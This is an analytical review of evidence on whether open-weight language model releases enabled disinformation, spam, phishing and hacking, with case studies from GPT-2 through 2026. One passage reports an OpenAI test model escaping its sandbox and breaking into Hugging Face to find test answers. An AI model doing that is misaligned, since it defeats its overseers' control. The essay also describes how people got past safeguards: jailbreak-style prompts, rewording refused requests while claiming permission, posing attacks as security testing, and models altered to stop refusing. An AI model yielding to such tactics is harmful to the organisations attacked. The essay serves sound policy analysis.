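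By 20 August, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. One of the first, a team from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, took less than two months to build Grover, a similar model specialised in fake news. Readers found its propaganda more trustworthy than propaganda written by people. The team held back the largest version in May but sent it to researchers who asked by email. The lead author, Rowan Zellers, first looked up their names on Google. The team published that version in September.

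In June, Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Germany, announced that he had rebuilt the full model and planned to release it. He told Shevlane that the work took about 200 hours and $43,000 of computing, which Google had given him free, and that OpenAI's published code was "basically 80% of what you need". Google's tools seem to have caused much of the difficulty. *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, his account of the project, calls their documentation a Kafkaesque nightmare.

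OpenAI staff talked to Leahy but didn't fully persuade him. A researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian group concerned with superintelligent AI, then argued that GPT-2 was nearly harmless but that the habit of taking time over a release was worth protecting. Leahy changed his mind and did not release the weights. His copy was also much weaker than the original.

On 22 August, two days after OpenAI's third stage, Gokaslan and Cohen, two graduate students at Brown University, and their colleagues released a model with 1.5 billion parameters that generally scored between OpenAI's two largest GPT-2 models. They argued in *OpenGPT-2* that delaying a release works as a security measure only if the model is hard to replicate. They had used $500,000 worth of free computing from Google, mostly on unsuccessful experiments, and the first of their ten models was the best.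 Gokaslan told Shevlane that someone willing to wait a month or more could train such a model for under $10,000. In September the software company Salesforce released CTRL, which was slightly larger than GPT-2 and easier to steer.

Anyone could therefore download a rough equivalent of the full GPT-2 about eleven weeks before OpenAI published it. Howard's estimate of $100,000 was well above what Leahy used. His estimate of a couple of months was too short, because comparable weights took six months to become public. Shevlane puts the delay at four to seven months and calls the staged release a partial success.

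Several companies had cooperated. Hugging Face held back its own larger model, as did the Israeli firm AI21, which thought OpenAI was overstating the risk. The chip maker NVIDIA published the code for a model with 8.3 billion parameters but withheld the weights. These companies could not control when a model like GPT-2 became available, because that depended on whichever capable group was least reluctant to publish.

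Companies that sold computing power also had reasons to help. Google supplied the hardware for Grover, CTRL and both student projects, and Gokaslan thought the company wanted to show that such models were easiest to train on its chips. Google staff asked the Brown students to release their model quietly, though.

If others can rebuild a model, withholding its weights delays their access, and the length of the delay depends on what rebuilding costs. That cost can fall quickly. Willison (2024) noted in *28th May 2024* that a programmer could by then train the smallest GPT-2 from scratch in 90 minutes for $20.

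### Was the alarm false?

Little misuse of GPT-2 was observed in 2019, which counts against the most dramatic fear. Howard had told a journalist that people could now fill Twitter, email and the web with plausible prose and drown out everyone else. Misuse on that scale would have been hard to miss, and from August anyone could download, for free, a model that readers found nearly as convincing as the full one.

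It is much weaker evidence about anything smaller. OpenAI was mostly watching for misuse of models other than the full version it had feared. Until May the public had only the smallest version, and until late August nobody could download anything close to the full one. OpenAI published the full weights on the same day that it reported no strong evidence of misuse. Solaiman, who worked on the GPT-2 release, later wrote that serious research into social effects generally takes weeks or months and sometimes years.

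Small campaigns could also have gone unnoticed. If OpenAI had a one in ten chance of spotting each campaign, it would have missed all of ten campaigns about a third of the time (0.9^10 ≈ 0.35). Nobody knows the true chance of detection, but OpenAI had no logs, and its detector was too inaccurate to sweep the internet for machine-written text.

Jack Clark, who led OpenAI's policy team in 2019, has since offered a better criticism of the alarm. Willison (2024), in *3rd June 2024*, quotes him on how hard it is to foresee the severity of imagined harms and on the danger of using them to justify current policy. That is a good reason to distrust confident forecasts, including forecasts that nothing will happen. Even if GPT-2 was too clumsy to be worth misusing, stronger models may not be (a later section covers GPT-2's use in arguments about them).

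### Did caution cost little?

Most of the visible harm from the restriction fell on researchers. Zellers told Shevlane that OpenAI had offered his group a demonstration of a smaller version, without the weights or control over how the model picked its words. The group wanted that control to test harder-to-detect text, so it built Grover. The Brown students had also wanted to study GPT-2 and failed to get access. In both cases, the restriction helped prompt researchers to make copies, which made it less effective.

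The computing for Leahy's and the Brown students' projects was nominally worth more than half a million dollars, although Google paid for it and much of it was avoidable. The Brown students also had to reconstruct OpenAI's training data, and that work had lasting value. In 2023 people were still downloading their dataset nearly 500,000 times a month, according to Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023).

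Other people lost less, because the smaller versions were useful in the meantime. By July, a developer had built a code-completion tool on GPT-2. In the last stage, OpenAI withheld a model only twice the size of the one already public, for less than three months. On this evidence, the overall loss was probably modest because the delay was short and weaker versions were available. It could be far greater with a longer delay or no smaller versions. This assessment also leaves out the models that other companies held back after OpenAI's example, whose value nobody has estimated.

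Even if the delay had few drawbacks, whether it was worthwhile depends on its benefits. It gave OpenAI time to build a detector and its partners time for their studies, though they could have done some of that work with the weights already public. Whether it also prevented any misuse depends on what people would have done with the full model between February and August, when almost nobody outside OpenAI had it.

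## Disinformation, fraud and abusive text after GPT-J and LLaMA

GPT-2 often wrote incoherently, so it was a poor test of the fear that people would use free models to mass-produce lies. GPT-J, public from June 2021, and LLaMA, public from March 2023, were better tests because they wrote more fluently.

### The forecasts and a reply

Researchers expected such models to reduce the cost of deception. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* warned in 2021 that they would make harmful content cheaper to produce. *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (2023), by researchers at OpenAI, Georgetown and Stanford, set out how propagandists might use language models. *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* describes a common concern that AI could "supercharge" covert campaigns by letting them mass-produce text at low cost.

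Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubted that the LLaMA leak would lead to widespread misuse. Days after the leak, they wrote in a post for the Knight First Amendment Institute that GPT-J was only slightly less capable than LLaMA and had long been public, yet they knew of no documented malicious use of such models apart from one research study.

They thought it unlikely that the misuse had happened but gone unreported, because plenty of other misuse had come to light. Students had cheated on homework, AI-written submissions had overwhelmed a science-fiction magazine, and a university had sent an AI-written condolence message after a shooting. People did these things to save time or make money, and they didn't need open weights to do them, since OpenAI could hardly stop a student from asking ChatGPT for an essay. But these cases are weaker evidence than they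 seem that disinformation would also have been reported. Propagandists try much harder to hide than cheating students do, so we should expect to hear about the students first.

Narayanan and Kapoor's main argument, which they credit to Seth Lazar, is that the cost of producing lies never limited influence campaigns. Spam may be similar, since a spammer's main difficulty is finding the few people who will fall for the scam. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a classic paper arguing that spammers deliberately make their messages less convincing so that anyone who answers is likely to be an easy victim.

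How much this matters depends on how much of a campaign's budget goes on writing. If writing takes a tenth of the budget, free text lets the same money pay for a campaign only about 11% larger (1 ÷ 0.9). If it takes half, the campaign can double. Russia's Internet Research Agency, which targeted the 2016 American election without language models, gives a rough idea of the share. According to *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*, 400 people there produced almost 1,000 items a week at the height of the campaign. That is two or three items per person per week, many as short as a tweet or a meme. Some of the staff may have worked on other things, but writing does not seem to have limited the agency.

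The two men also proposed, as a test, that people should rethink the risk if there were still no reports of malicious use a few months after LLaMA's release. They thought the biggest danger was personalised conversation with victims, which matters more for fraud than cheaper generic text does.

### GPT-4chan

One well-known abuse of GPT-J came in 2022, when Yannic Kilcher, a machine-learning researcher with a YouTube channel, fine-tuned the model on three and a half years of posts from a particularly toxic board on 4chan. The newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge recounts what followed. Several bots running the model wrote more than 30,000 posts on the same board in 48 hours. Kilcher called it a prank and put the weights on Hugging Face, where people downloaded them over a thousand times. Hugging Face first removed the tool that let people try the model on its website, then blocked downloads,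 because it could find no licence or access check that would limit the model to research.

Kilcher needed open weights for this, or at least they made it far easier. He could train the model to be hostile, which developers of hosted models try to prevent, and nobody could stop him partway through by closing his account. The harm on the board itself was probably small, since its users were already writing similar posts. The thousand copies already downloaded are a bigger worry, because blocking the download page did not remove them and the same model could do more harm on a forum for teenagers.

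### Operators who switched to open models

The best evidence on political propaganda comes from operators who switched from a hosted model to an open one, because their earlier activity shows roughly what they could do without the open model.

John Mark Dougan, a former US Marine living in Moscow, ran a fake American news site called DC Weekly. Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025), in *Generative propaganda*, analysed 22,889 of its articles from April to November 2023. Until 20 September the site copied stories from outlets such as RT and The Gateway Pundit almost word for word. After that it used OpenAI's GPT-3 to rewrite stories from Fox News and Russian state media with a chosen slant. Stray notes from the model at the end of some articles revealed this. Daily output rose to 2.4 times its level in the busier earlier months, and the range of topics widened. In a survey experiment, the new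 articles were as persuasive as the old ones. Other things may have changed at the site that month, so the increase may not all be due to the model.

Most of these articles were there to make DC Weekly look like a newspaper, so that it could carry a small number of invented stories, largely about Ukrainian corruption. Tens of thousands of people on social media, including members of Congress, repeated one about President Zelensky buying luxury yachts.

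In the spring of 2024, Dougan's sites began to have trouble accessing Western AI systems. An officer of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, made some of his payments to Dougan after that, according to a Washington Post article reprinted in the Sun Journal. The GRU also financed a dedicated AI server, according to an account by the monitoring company NewsGuard in the AI Incident Database.

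Recorded Future's *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025) argues that CopyCop, the security firm's name for Dougan's wider network, probably used one of two versions of Meta's small Llama 3 model, with eight billion parameters, that other people had altered to stop it refusing requests. Dougan had himself mentioned an "uncensored" Llama, and a script he showed on French television used Ollama, a program for running downloaded models. One article also contained a stray note in which the model gave its knowledge cutoff as January 2023. The exact version is a guess, since Meta gives the cutoff as March 2023 and models often misstate their own cutoffs. But it seems well supported that he ran an altered open model of some kind.

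CopyCop set up more than 300 sites in the first nine months of 2025, some in languages new to it, such as Turkish and Swahili. Yet Recorded Future found the network's methods broadly unchanged, with "only marginal improvements". One of the firm's analysts had been much more emphatic a year earlier, telling TNW (2024) that language models had given CopyCop "unprecedented reach and effectiveness". The 2025 report still calls the network's impact significant, but attributes the high engagement to targeted fabrications, such as deepfakes and fake interviews, that friendly influencers promoted. Of 35 new sites aimed at Americans, 29 had only republished rewritten news.

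Running his own model also had drawbacks for Dougan. Removing a model's refusals can make it worse at following instructions, and CopyCop's sites published several of his model's confused replies by mistake. In January 2025 he complained that there were no very good models for amplifying Russian news, and he asked the state news agency TASS for articles to fine-tune one on. He continued despite these problems, and Clemson University's Media Forensics Hub has since published a report on the same network's activity around Hungary's 2026 election.

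A network of bots on X made the same switch in 2024. In *Digital Yard Signs*, Linvill and Warren (2024) identified at least 686 accounts that posed as American conservatives and replied to other people's posts, mostly in support of Republican candidates. One reply in May included a statement that it came from a language model trained by OpenAI. From June the replies came from Dolphin, a family of open-weight models fine-tuned to refuse less, and often included the model's name. The operators had apparently copied a prompt from the blog of Dolphin's creator, promising the model a $2,000 tip whenever it obeyed and warning that a kitten would die whenever it didn't.

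The network's output jumped in mid-June. The increase could be due to the new model or to the first presidential debate, which was also due that month and gave the operators good reason to post more.

| Operation | Model | Operator | Output | Known reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internet Research Agency, 2016 | none | Russian organisation, 400 staff | almost 1,000 items a week at its height | an estimated 126 million Facebook users |
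| GPT-4chan, 2022 | GPT-J, fine-tuned | Yannic Kilcher | over 30,000 posts in two days | not measured |
| DC Weekly, 2023 | OpenAI's GPT-3, hosted | Dougan | 2.4 times its earlier rate | tens of thousands repeated one false story |
| Bots on X, 2024 | OpenAI's, then Dolphin | unknown, perhaps American | over 130,000 posts in eight months | 2,453 reposts, 3,131 likes |
| CopyCop, 2025 | altered Llama 3 | Dougan, with GRU money | over 300 new sites | high for items that influencers shared, no total |

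The bots on X wrote about 3,800 posts a week, nearly four times as many as the Internet Research Agency wrote with 400 people. They got only one like for every 42 posts, but because they replied under popular accounts, each post got a few dozen views, which could add up to several million. A view of a reply matters little, however, and Linvill said in Axios' *AI is already making it easier to spread election lies* (2024) that such posts alone were unlikely to sway many voters.

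These cases mostly support Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about distribution. So does Operation Overload, a pro-Russian campaign described in Reader Supported News' *A Pro-Russia Disinformation Campaign Is Using Free AI Tools*. Its operators email their own fakes to hundreds of newsrooms and fact-checkers and ask them to investigate, which only makes sense if the operators find it harder to get attention than to produce content.

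Distributing disinformation may be getting easier, however. Menczer, a computer scientist at Indiana University who studies bots, points out that platforms have relaxed or dropped moderation and now pay for engaging posts whether or not they are true. Models could also get better at persuasion. *InfoOps Bench* (2026) cites research in which further training and careful prompting made models over 50% more persuasive on political issues, and anyone with the weights can do that kind of training. But the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) notes a lack of evidence about whether large disinformation campaigns work, with or without AI.

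### Operators who stayed with hosted models

Many propagandists have kept using large companies' chatbots. *InfoOps Bench* lists reports from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Microsoft on state-backed use of their own models. In one case, OpenAI banned a group of ChatGPT accounts that very likely came from Russia. OpenAI doesn't offer its models there, so the operators connected through virtual private networks, which disguise a user's location. They wrote prompts in Russian and asked for comments, mostly in English, to post on Substack, Telegram, X, Facebook and LinkedIn. They also told ChatGPT to hide any sign that they were Russian.

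Many of the comments promoted the International Burke Institute, a self-described community of experts that publishes an index praising Russia. Its website was still online and being updated when the Council on Foreign Relations described the operation in *The influence operation that ran on borrowed reputations*. The ban removed the operators' accounts but did not take down their outlet, much as Dougan's loss of access in 2024 had not taken down his sites.

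This operation looks a lot like the ones that used open models. The operators wanted the same kind of text and had the same trouble getting anyone to read it. The main difference is that OpenAI could see the prompts, including the instruction to hide the operators' nationality, while researchers studying CopyCop and the bots on X had to work from traces of model use in published text.

Much of what is known about such operations comes from this kind of carelessness. Menczer's *Swarms of AI bots can sway people's beliefs* describes how he and his colleagues found over a thousand bots promoting cryptocurrency scams on Twitter in mid-2023, because their operators had let a few telltale posts through. In each open-model case above, the operator was either careless or, like Kilcher, open about what he had done. A more careful operator with a better model would leave far fewer traces, so the documented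 cases probably make open-model propaganda look clumsier than it is.

### Did the text follow the weights or the chatbot?

Several research groups have tried to measure how much machine-written text there is over time, which case reports can't show. ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022, 17 months after GPT-J and three months before the LLaMA leak. If freely available weights were enough to cause a large increase in machine-written text, the increase should have begun in those 17 months.

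*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) provides the longest record of AI text on the web, based on 5.1 million pages sampled from 71 archive snapshots. The share of pages containing text that AI had written or edited grew by 0.2 percentage points a year from January 2019 to February 2023, then by 4.6 points a year until January 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that. By August 2026 it was about 24%.

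The early estimates are flat partly because of the method. Visokay and colleagues estimated their detectors' false alarm rate by running them on pages from before 2022 and assuming that very few of those pages were machine-written. The study therefore provides little evidence about GPT-2, or about GPT-J in its first six months. A large increase in GPT-J text in 2022 should still have shown up.

The later figures are hard to attribute to any one release. The first period ends in the month Meta announced LLaMA, three months after ChatGPT came out. The fastest growth begins in the month DeepSeek published R1, but by then companies were building AI into many kinds of writing software. The figures also don't measure abuse. Nearly four fifths of the growth came from sites that few important sites link to, such as a dog-walking service in Louisville and a Swedish rabbit breeder.

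In *Machine-Made Media*, Hanley and Durumeric (2023) studied something closer to the feared misuse. They ran a detector over 15.46 million articles published between January 2022 and May 2023 on 3,074 news sites. The machine-written share rose from 0.39% to 2.22% on sites known for misinformation and from 0.88% to 1.39% on mainstream sites. A statistical test for a break in the trend found a marked increase on misinformation sites and small mainstream sites after ChatGPT's release, but not on large mainstream sites.

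Two details suggest that ChatGPT was responsible for some of this. Articles containing its error messages, such as "as an AI language model", rose from almost none at the start of 2022 to nearly six a day by the end of April 2023. Machine-written text also dipped between February and March 2023, around the time of the LLaMA leak, as American searches for ChatGPT fell. Hanley and Durumeric call the fall in searches only a possible explanation, and three sites that stopped publishing AI text account for much of the dip.

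The study ends two months after the leak, too soon to judge LLaMA's effect. Its absolute numbers are uncertain because the detector wrongly flags about 1% of human-written articles, more than the share it flagged on misinformation sites in 2022. The increase it measured is more reliable, since the same error applies throughout.

The timing is similar on Reddit. La Cava, Aiello and Tagarelli (2025), in *Machines in the Crowd?*, examined nine million longer comments from 51 forums between 2022 and 2024. The first measurable rise in machine-like text came in November 2022. They attribute it to convenience, because using a language model had generally required installing software and knowing how to program until ChatGPT let people type into a text box. The one exception was a forum for teenagers, where the detector picked up some very poor machine-like text before ChatGPT.

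Debate forums had less AI text than almost any other kind of forum, and the share on r/politics never exceeded 1.28% in any month. This is only limited evidence against a flood of political propaganda, because La Cava and colleagues counted only comments of at least 250 tokens (about 190 words) that the detector was nearly certain were AI-written. Lowering the required certainty from 99% to 95% doubled their estimate. The one-line replies that the bots on X specialised in would not have been counted. They also found that where AI and human comments differed clearly in popularity, the AI comments nearly always got more votes, including on r/politics in August and October 2024.

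None of these detectors can identify which model wrote a text. The case for ChatGPT as the cause rests on timing, and is strong for 2022 and early 2023. The timing doesn't show that ease of use was the only reason, because ChatGPT also wrote much better than GPT-J. After the spring of 2023, hosted and open models were improving together, so timing can no longer separate their effects.

### Spam and phishing

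Fraudsters use language models on a large scale. Researchers at Columbia, the University of Chicago and the email security company Barracuda studied hundreds of thousands of malicious emails that Barracuda had caught. They estimated that by April 2025 models had written at least 51% of the spam. The figure was 14% for business email compromise, in which a fraudster typically poses as a boss or supplier to get someone to transfer money.

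The share had climbed steadily since ChatGPT's launch, but this study can't show whether open models had started the trend earlier. The researchers tuned their detectors on the assumption that people had written practically every email from before ChatGPT, so their method would have counted any spam written with GPT-J in 2022 as human-written.

The models don't seem to have changed the fraud itself much. The lead author, Hao, told Columbia Engineering that attackers mainly used AI to tidy up their writing and had kept their old strategies. Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025) adds that attackers seem to test different wordings to see which get past filters and attract the most clicks, as advertisers do. So although half of all spam is machine-written, the amount of spam and the money people lose to it haven't necessarily doubled.

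Personal targeting could do more damage. In *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, researchers took the email addresses of 7,700 participants, searched the web for information about each one, and had a model write a tailored message. People clicked on these almost three times as often as on generic phishing emails, whether a person or a model had written the generic ones. This fits what Narayanan and Kapoor expected. Using a model to write generic emails gained the attacker no extra clicks, while automating the research on each victim gained many. The result also weakens their comparison with spam, because researching a victim used to be slow and the model did it at very little cost.

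### What the releases added

The open releases probably made little difference to spam. A request to polish a sales email or a payment reminder looks innocent, so a hosted chatbot will usually help, and a spammer has little need for a private model. The same is true of much phishing. Tools that criminals sell to each other are a partial exception, which the next section covers.

Propaganda is harder to judge, but Dougan's history allows a rough estimate. DC Weekly published about 2.4 times as many articles per day with GPT-3 as it had before he used any language model. If losing hosted access would have sent him back to copying and pasting, and Llama let him keep up the GPT-3 rate, then without Llama he would have published about 58% fewer articles. This estimate is high, because he could also have tried virtual private networks, as the Burke Institute's promoters did, or another company's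 service. The effect on what people read and believed was surely much smaller, since his successes depended on influencers and fabricated scandals.

Open weights mainly protected Dougan against being cut off. The bots on X had the same protection, although there is no sign that OpenAI had banned them before they switched. A propagandist whose accounts are banned can now move to an open model, with some inconvenience and some loss of quality. Without open models, the ban might have stopped months of output. The bans in developers' threat reports are therefore less effective than they look, which is a real harm of the releases even if every campaign would have existed without them.

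Open models most clearly added to the supply of abusive and sexual text, because most developers of hosted models long refused to provide it. AI Dungeon, an online text adventure, ran on GPT-3. In April 2021 its maker, Latitude, began filtering players' stories after OpenAI objected to sexual scenes involving children. Some players left for NovelAI, a rival that launched that summer with fine-tuned versions of EleutherAI's open models. The demand already existed on the hosted service, so at first the open release only moved it. But EleutherAI could not require a filter from people who used its weights, as OpenAI could with Latitude. The resulting harm is very hard to estimate. Much of this writing is private fiction for adults and may hurt nobody, but a chatbot that plays a child in sexual scenes is much more troubling, and people who run one at home leave no record for researchers to count.

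## Hacking and malware built on released models

Developers train hosted models to refuse to write malware, so hackers have more reason than spammers to want a private model. Starting in spring 2023, sellers on criminal forums advertised chatbots that would not refuse.

### WormGPT

The best-known hacking service built on a released model was WormGPT, which a user called Last put up for sale on HackForums, an English-language hacking forum. The security company SlashNext got access to it and reported in July 2023, in a post quoted by Security Affairs, that it ran on GPT-J. Krebs on Security (2023) traced Last to Rafael Morais, a 23-year-old Portuguese programmer, who said the service had used GPT-J since its launch.

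SlashNext asked WormGPT for an email that would trick an employee into paying a fake invoice, and called the result "remarkably persuasive". Two people who commented under the Krebs article thought the same email was full of obvious warning signs. Morais said WormGPT was no different from any other uncensored AI, or from ChatGPT with a jailbreak, which is a prompt that gets a model to answer requests it would normally refuse. His claim is fairly believable because sellers rarely admit this about their products. It suggests that GPT-J saved his customers some trouble but gave them little they couldn't have got from ChatGPT.

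The business was small. Morais claimed about 200 paying customers. In *Malla*, the first systematic study of such services, Lin, Liao and colleagues (2024) traced 84 payments worth $28,325 made to two of WormGPT's cryptocurrency addresses between 20 July and 12 September 2023. By August, Morais had banned requests about ransomware and financial crime. WormGPT later announced that it was closing because of media pressure. Neither Krebs nor Lin and colleagues name anyone who lost money to something WormGPT wrote.

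### What the underground services ran on

Lin and colleagues searched 13,353 listings on nine underground markets and forums, from November 2022 to October 2023, and found 25 advertisements for 14 LLM services. They added 198 free chatbots from Poe and FlowGPT, two public websites where people share customised chatbots, after checking that each could produce usable malicious code, a phishing email or a fake website. They called all 212 "Mallas", short for malicious LLM applications.

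The researchers obtained nine working services. They also paid for WormGPT, FraudGPT and BLACKHATGPT but never received access, and the seller of DarkBERT grew suspicious of their questions and turned them away. Some sellers in this market seem to have been swindling other criminals.

They identified the model behind seven of these from source code, network traffic and a classifier trained to recognise each model's output. Six ran on OpenAI's hosted models, and the seventh, FreedomGPT, ran on an altered version of Llama 2, an open-weight model. Of the free chatbots, 174 used GPT-3.5, 22 used other hosted models, and two used Pygmalion-13B, a derivative of Meta's LLaMA.

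One in seven of the paid services and about 1% of the free ones therefore ran on open weights. The paid figure rests on very few cases, and counting WormGPT would raise it to two in eight. The free figure is less informative than it seems because people on Poe and FlowGPT could choose only from the models those sites offered. Lin and colleagues also write that criminals frequently used "uncensored" models, but they apply that word to OpenAI's hosted Davinci-002 and Davinci-003 as well as to open-weight models. Those two OpenAI models powered three of the four paid services in the "uncensored" group.

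Prices ran from $5 to $199, mostly for a monthly subscription, while one conventional computer worm cost $399. Buyers didn't get much for their money:

- About two thirds of the malicious code from the two best services compiled, meaning a computer could at least run it. Both used OpenAI's models. For FreedomGPT the figure was 21%.
- The researchers asked for attacks on two known flaws in a particular program. The nine services produced 50, of which 22 compiled and none worked.
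- In a survey of 83 people, participants recognised 78% of the services' phishing emails as phishing, compared with 69% of phishing emails from before GPT-3.5.

Lin and colleagues also looked for the services' output in real attacks. They compared their samples with 71 recent phishing emails, 36,343 phishing pages and a database of reported malware, and found no match. This is a weak test, because a model's output varies slightly each time and the malware check could detect only exact copies.

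The study also shows that withdrawing a hosted model can disable criminal services built on it. WolfGPT, Evil-GPT and DarkGPT stopped working when OpenAI retired the two Davinci models in January 2024, while FreedomGPT was still running in March. Meta could not have cut off anyone using Llama 2, an open model, in the same way.

### LameHug

In July 2025 CERT-UA, Ukraine's computer emergency response team, reported malware called LameHug that used a language model while it ran. Attackers had emailed it to government bodies in files disguised as documents or AI programs. Once someone opened the file, the malware sent written task descriptions to Qwen2.5-Coder, an open-weight model from Alibaba with 32 billion parameters, and ran the commands the model returned, according to The Hacker News (2025). The AI Incident Database's *APT28* page calls LameHug the first known malware to include a language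 model. The page also reports that CERT-UA attributed LameHug, with moderate confidence, to APT28, a hacking group that Western governments link to Russian military intelligence.

The model contributed very little to LAMEHUG. MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods, describes its output as one-line commands for collecting system information and documents. A competent programmer could have written these in advance. Securitricks' *Analyzing LAMEHUG* (2025) summarises an analysis that judged the attack to be a proof of concept, but the attackers did steal documents by sending the files they collected to their own servers.

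The attackers behind the LameHug malware used Qwen, an open-weight model, but a closed model would probably have worked just as well, because a request to list the files in a folder looks harmless. They also didn't use the main freedom that open weights give, which is to run the model themselves. LameHug reached Qwen through Hugging Face's hosted service, so Hugging Face could have cut off its access.

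### Chinese hackers and Chinese models

The most detailed case of 2026 comes from Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks. In July it described a hacker in Zhuhai, China, who had connected a DeepSeek model to Hermes Agent, an open-source program that lets a model use other software. The hacker sent instructions over Telegram, and the model looked for vulnerable computers, downloaded published attack code and tried it on them without further help.

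None of these automated attacks succeeded. In one recorded session, DeepSeek gave up on one product as a poor target, picked another, and sampled about 100 of the 25,209 Chinese systems that ran it. It probed roughly 40 and found three with a vulnerable version, but their settings blocked the attack. Working by hand, the hacker took data from three organisations and ran commands on 11 other systems. *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI to Orchestrate Vulnerability Exploits* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the campaign had targets in three countries, including China and Malaysia.

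Unit 42 argues that the automated attacks only narrowly failed and would have breached systems with weaker default settings. That may be right, but none of them broke in, and Unit 42 is part of Palo Alto Networks, which sells protection against such attacks. The model helped most clearly by speeding up target selection. Unit 42 estimates that it did hundreds of hours of this work in minutes.

The hacker had also set up two hosted coding tools, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Unit 42 thinks their developers' controls made them less useful to him, and OpenAI confirmed that its safeguards had blocked requests and that it had disabled an account it believes was linked to the campaign. So a Western hosted model might not have met his needs. But he used DeepSeek through the company's own API, so he could have done the same things if DeepSeek had kept its weights secret and sold the same lightly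 guarded service.

TeamT5, a Taiwanese security firm, reports a much larger effect. Hacking groups affiliated with the Chinese state more than doubled their attacks after they began using AI for routine tasks and malware development, according to Bloomberg's *China’s Hackers Use DeepSeek for Attacks, Researchers Say* (2026). This before-and-after comparison has no control group, so the attacks might have increased anyway, or TeamT5 might have become better at detecting them.

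It is also unclear how much of any increase came from open models. TeamT5 could not always tell which model the hackers had used, and BigGo ファイナンス's *中国系国家ハッカー、DeepSeek AI活用で攻撃量が倍増＝研究者* (2026) adds that Chinese attackers use ChatGPT and Claude Code when those are useful.

According to the Thai news site RYT9 (2026), the hackers prefer DeepSeek to the more capable Kimi K3 partly because DeepSeek's safeguards are looser. This suggests they may use a hosted service, since anyone running K3's weights can strip out its safeguards. But Bloomberg also mentions that hackers like being able to customise DeepSeek, which points towards downloaded weights. Probably some use a hosted service and others run the weights themselves. K3's weights had only come out that summer, and few groups would have had the hardware to run them.

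### Attacks through hosted models

The best-documented attacks used closed models. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group it judged to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude Code against about 30 organisations and broken into a small number of them. The attackers presented the work to the model as legitimate security testing, and Anthropic estimated that the model carried out 80 to 90% of it.

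A less skilled attacker did something similar on his own. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) describes an OALABS Research investigation into a young man in Addis Ababa who used Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 to hack at least 14 companies. His instructions were often vague, and Claude supplied the missing details. The two models flagged only ten policy violations in more than 1,000 sessions. Each time, he reworded the request more mildly and repeated that he had permission.

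| Case | Model | Who served the model | How the case came to light | Known damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WormGPT, 2023 | reportedly GPT-J | the seller | public advertisements | no named victims |
| LameHug, 2025 | Qwen2.5-Coder | Hugging Face | emails to Ukrainian officials | stolen files, amount unknown |
| Espionage campaign, 2025 | Claude | Anthropic | Anthropic's monitoring | a few of about 30 targets |
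| Addis Ababa hacker, 2026 | Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 | Anthropic and OpenAI | a copy of his working files | at least 14 companies |
| Zhuhai hacker, 2026 | DeepSeek | DeepSeek | his agent exposed his files online | data from three organisations and commands run on 11 systems, all by hand |

The two cases involving closed models caused more damage than the three involving open-weight ones. Apart from WormGPT's seller, everyone in the table sent requests to a company's servers. None of these cases shows a hacker breaking into anything with a model run on a private machine, the use people worry about most when developers release weights.

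### Do hackers prefer the strongest model?

One possible reason is that attackers want the most capable model they can get, and that has always been a hosted one. The evidence fits this only loosely. Of the free chatbots in the Malla study, 174 used GPT-3.5 and only six used the more capable GPT-4. Lin and colleagues suggest that people chose GPT-3.5 because it had no query limit and more jailbreaks were available for it. Three years later, Chinese hackers were choosing DeepSeek over Kimi K3, and the man in Zhuhai also mainly used DeepSeek, although he had the Western tools installed.

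Attackers seem to want a model that is good enough, cheap and unlikely to block them. In 2023 they usually chose GPT-3.5, because open models wrote poor code and jailbreaks for GPT-3.5 were easy to find. If OpenAI and Anthropic refuse or ban more hackers, more hackers will presumably do what the Zhuhai hacker did.

Open models are also much closer to being good enough for hacking. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the security firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3 could complete 3 of 13 simulated multi-stage attacks, the firm's best result for an open model. Uren argues that the Addis Ababa hacker could now get the same level of automation from Qwen 3.6 on his own computer. Nobody has tested that claim on his attacks, but it is plausible because his hacking was fairly ordinary.

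### Or does private use go unseen?

The other explanation is that hackers already run open models privately and nobody notices. De Gregorio (2025) notes in *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* that it is hard to trace an attack to a particular open model.

An accident in July 2026 showed how hard it can be to identify the model behind an attack. OpenAI was testing an unreleased model's hacking skills with its safeguards turned off when the model escaped its test environment and broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers to the test. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and recorded what the intruder did, but its first public statement said it still did not know which model was responsible (quoted in Willison, 2026, *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*). Five days later, OpenAI disclosed that the model was its own. If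 a criminal had done the same with downloaded weights, no developer would have had records of the model's use to check.

Investigators sometimes see a hacker's own files, which are evidence that doesn't depend on any developer's monitoring. In the Addis Ababa and Zhuhai cases, the files indicated that the hackers used hosted services. This is weak evidence against a large hidden population of hackers running models privately. If half of all such hackers did so, there would still be a 25% chance that two random leaks included none of them (0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25). The leaks also weren't random, because hackers who leave their files exposed are probably also the ones who don't mind sending criminal requests to a company.

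There is at least some demand for private hacking models. In November 2026 the security firm malspark scanned all 3.27 million public model repositories on Hugging Face and found five "uncensored" models that someone had rigged with malware. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) reports that the five were downloaded 2,428 times in total. Three of them, with 482 downloads between them, had "cyber" and "uncensored" in their names. Some of the downloaders may have been curious hobbyists or automated scanners, and the number of infected machines is unknown. The malware put people looking for an unrestricted model at risk, and some of them probably wanted to attack somebody else.

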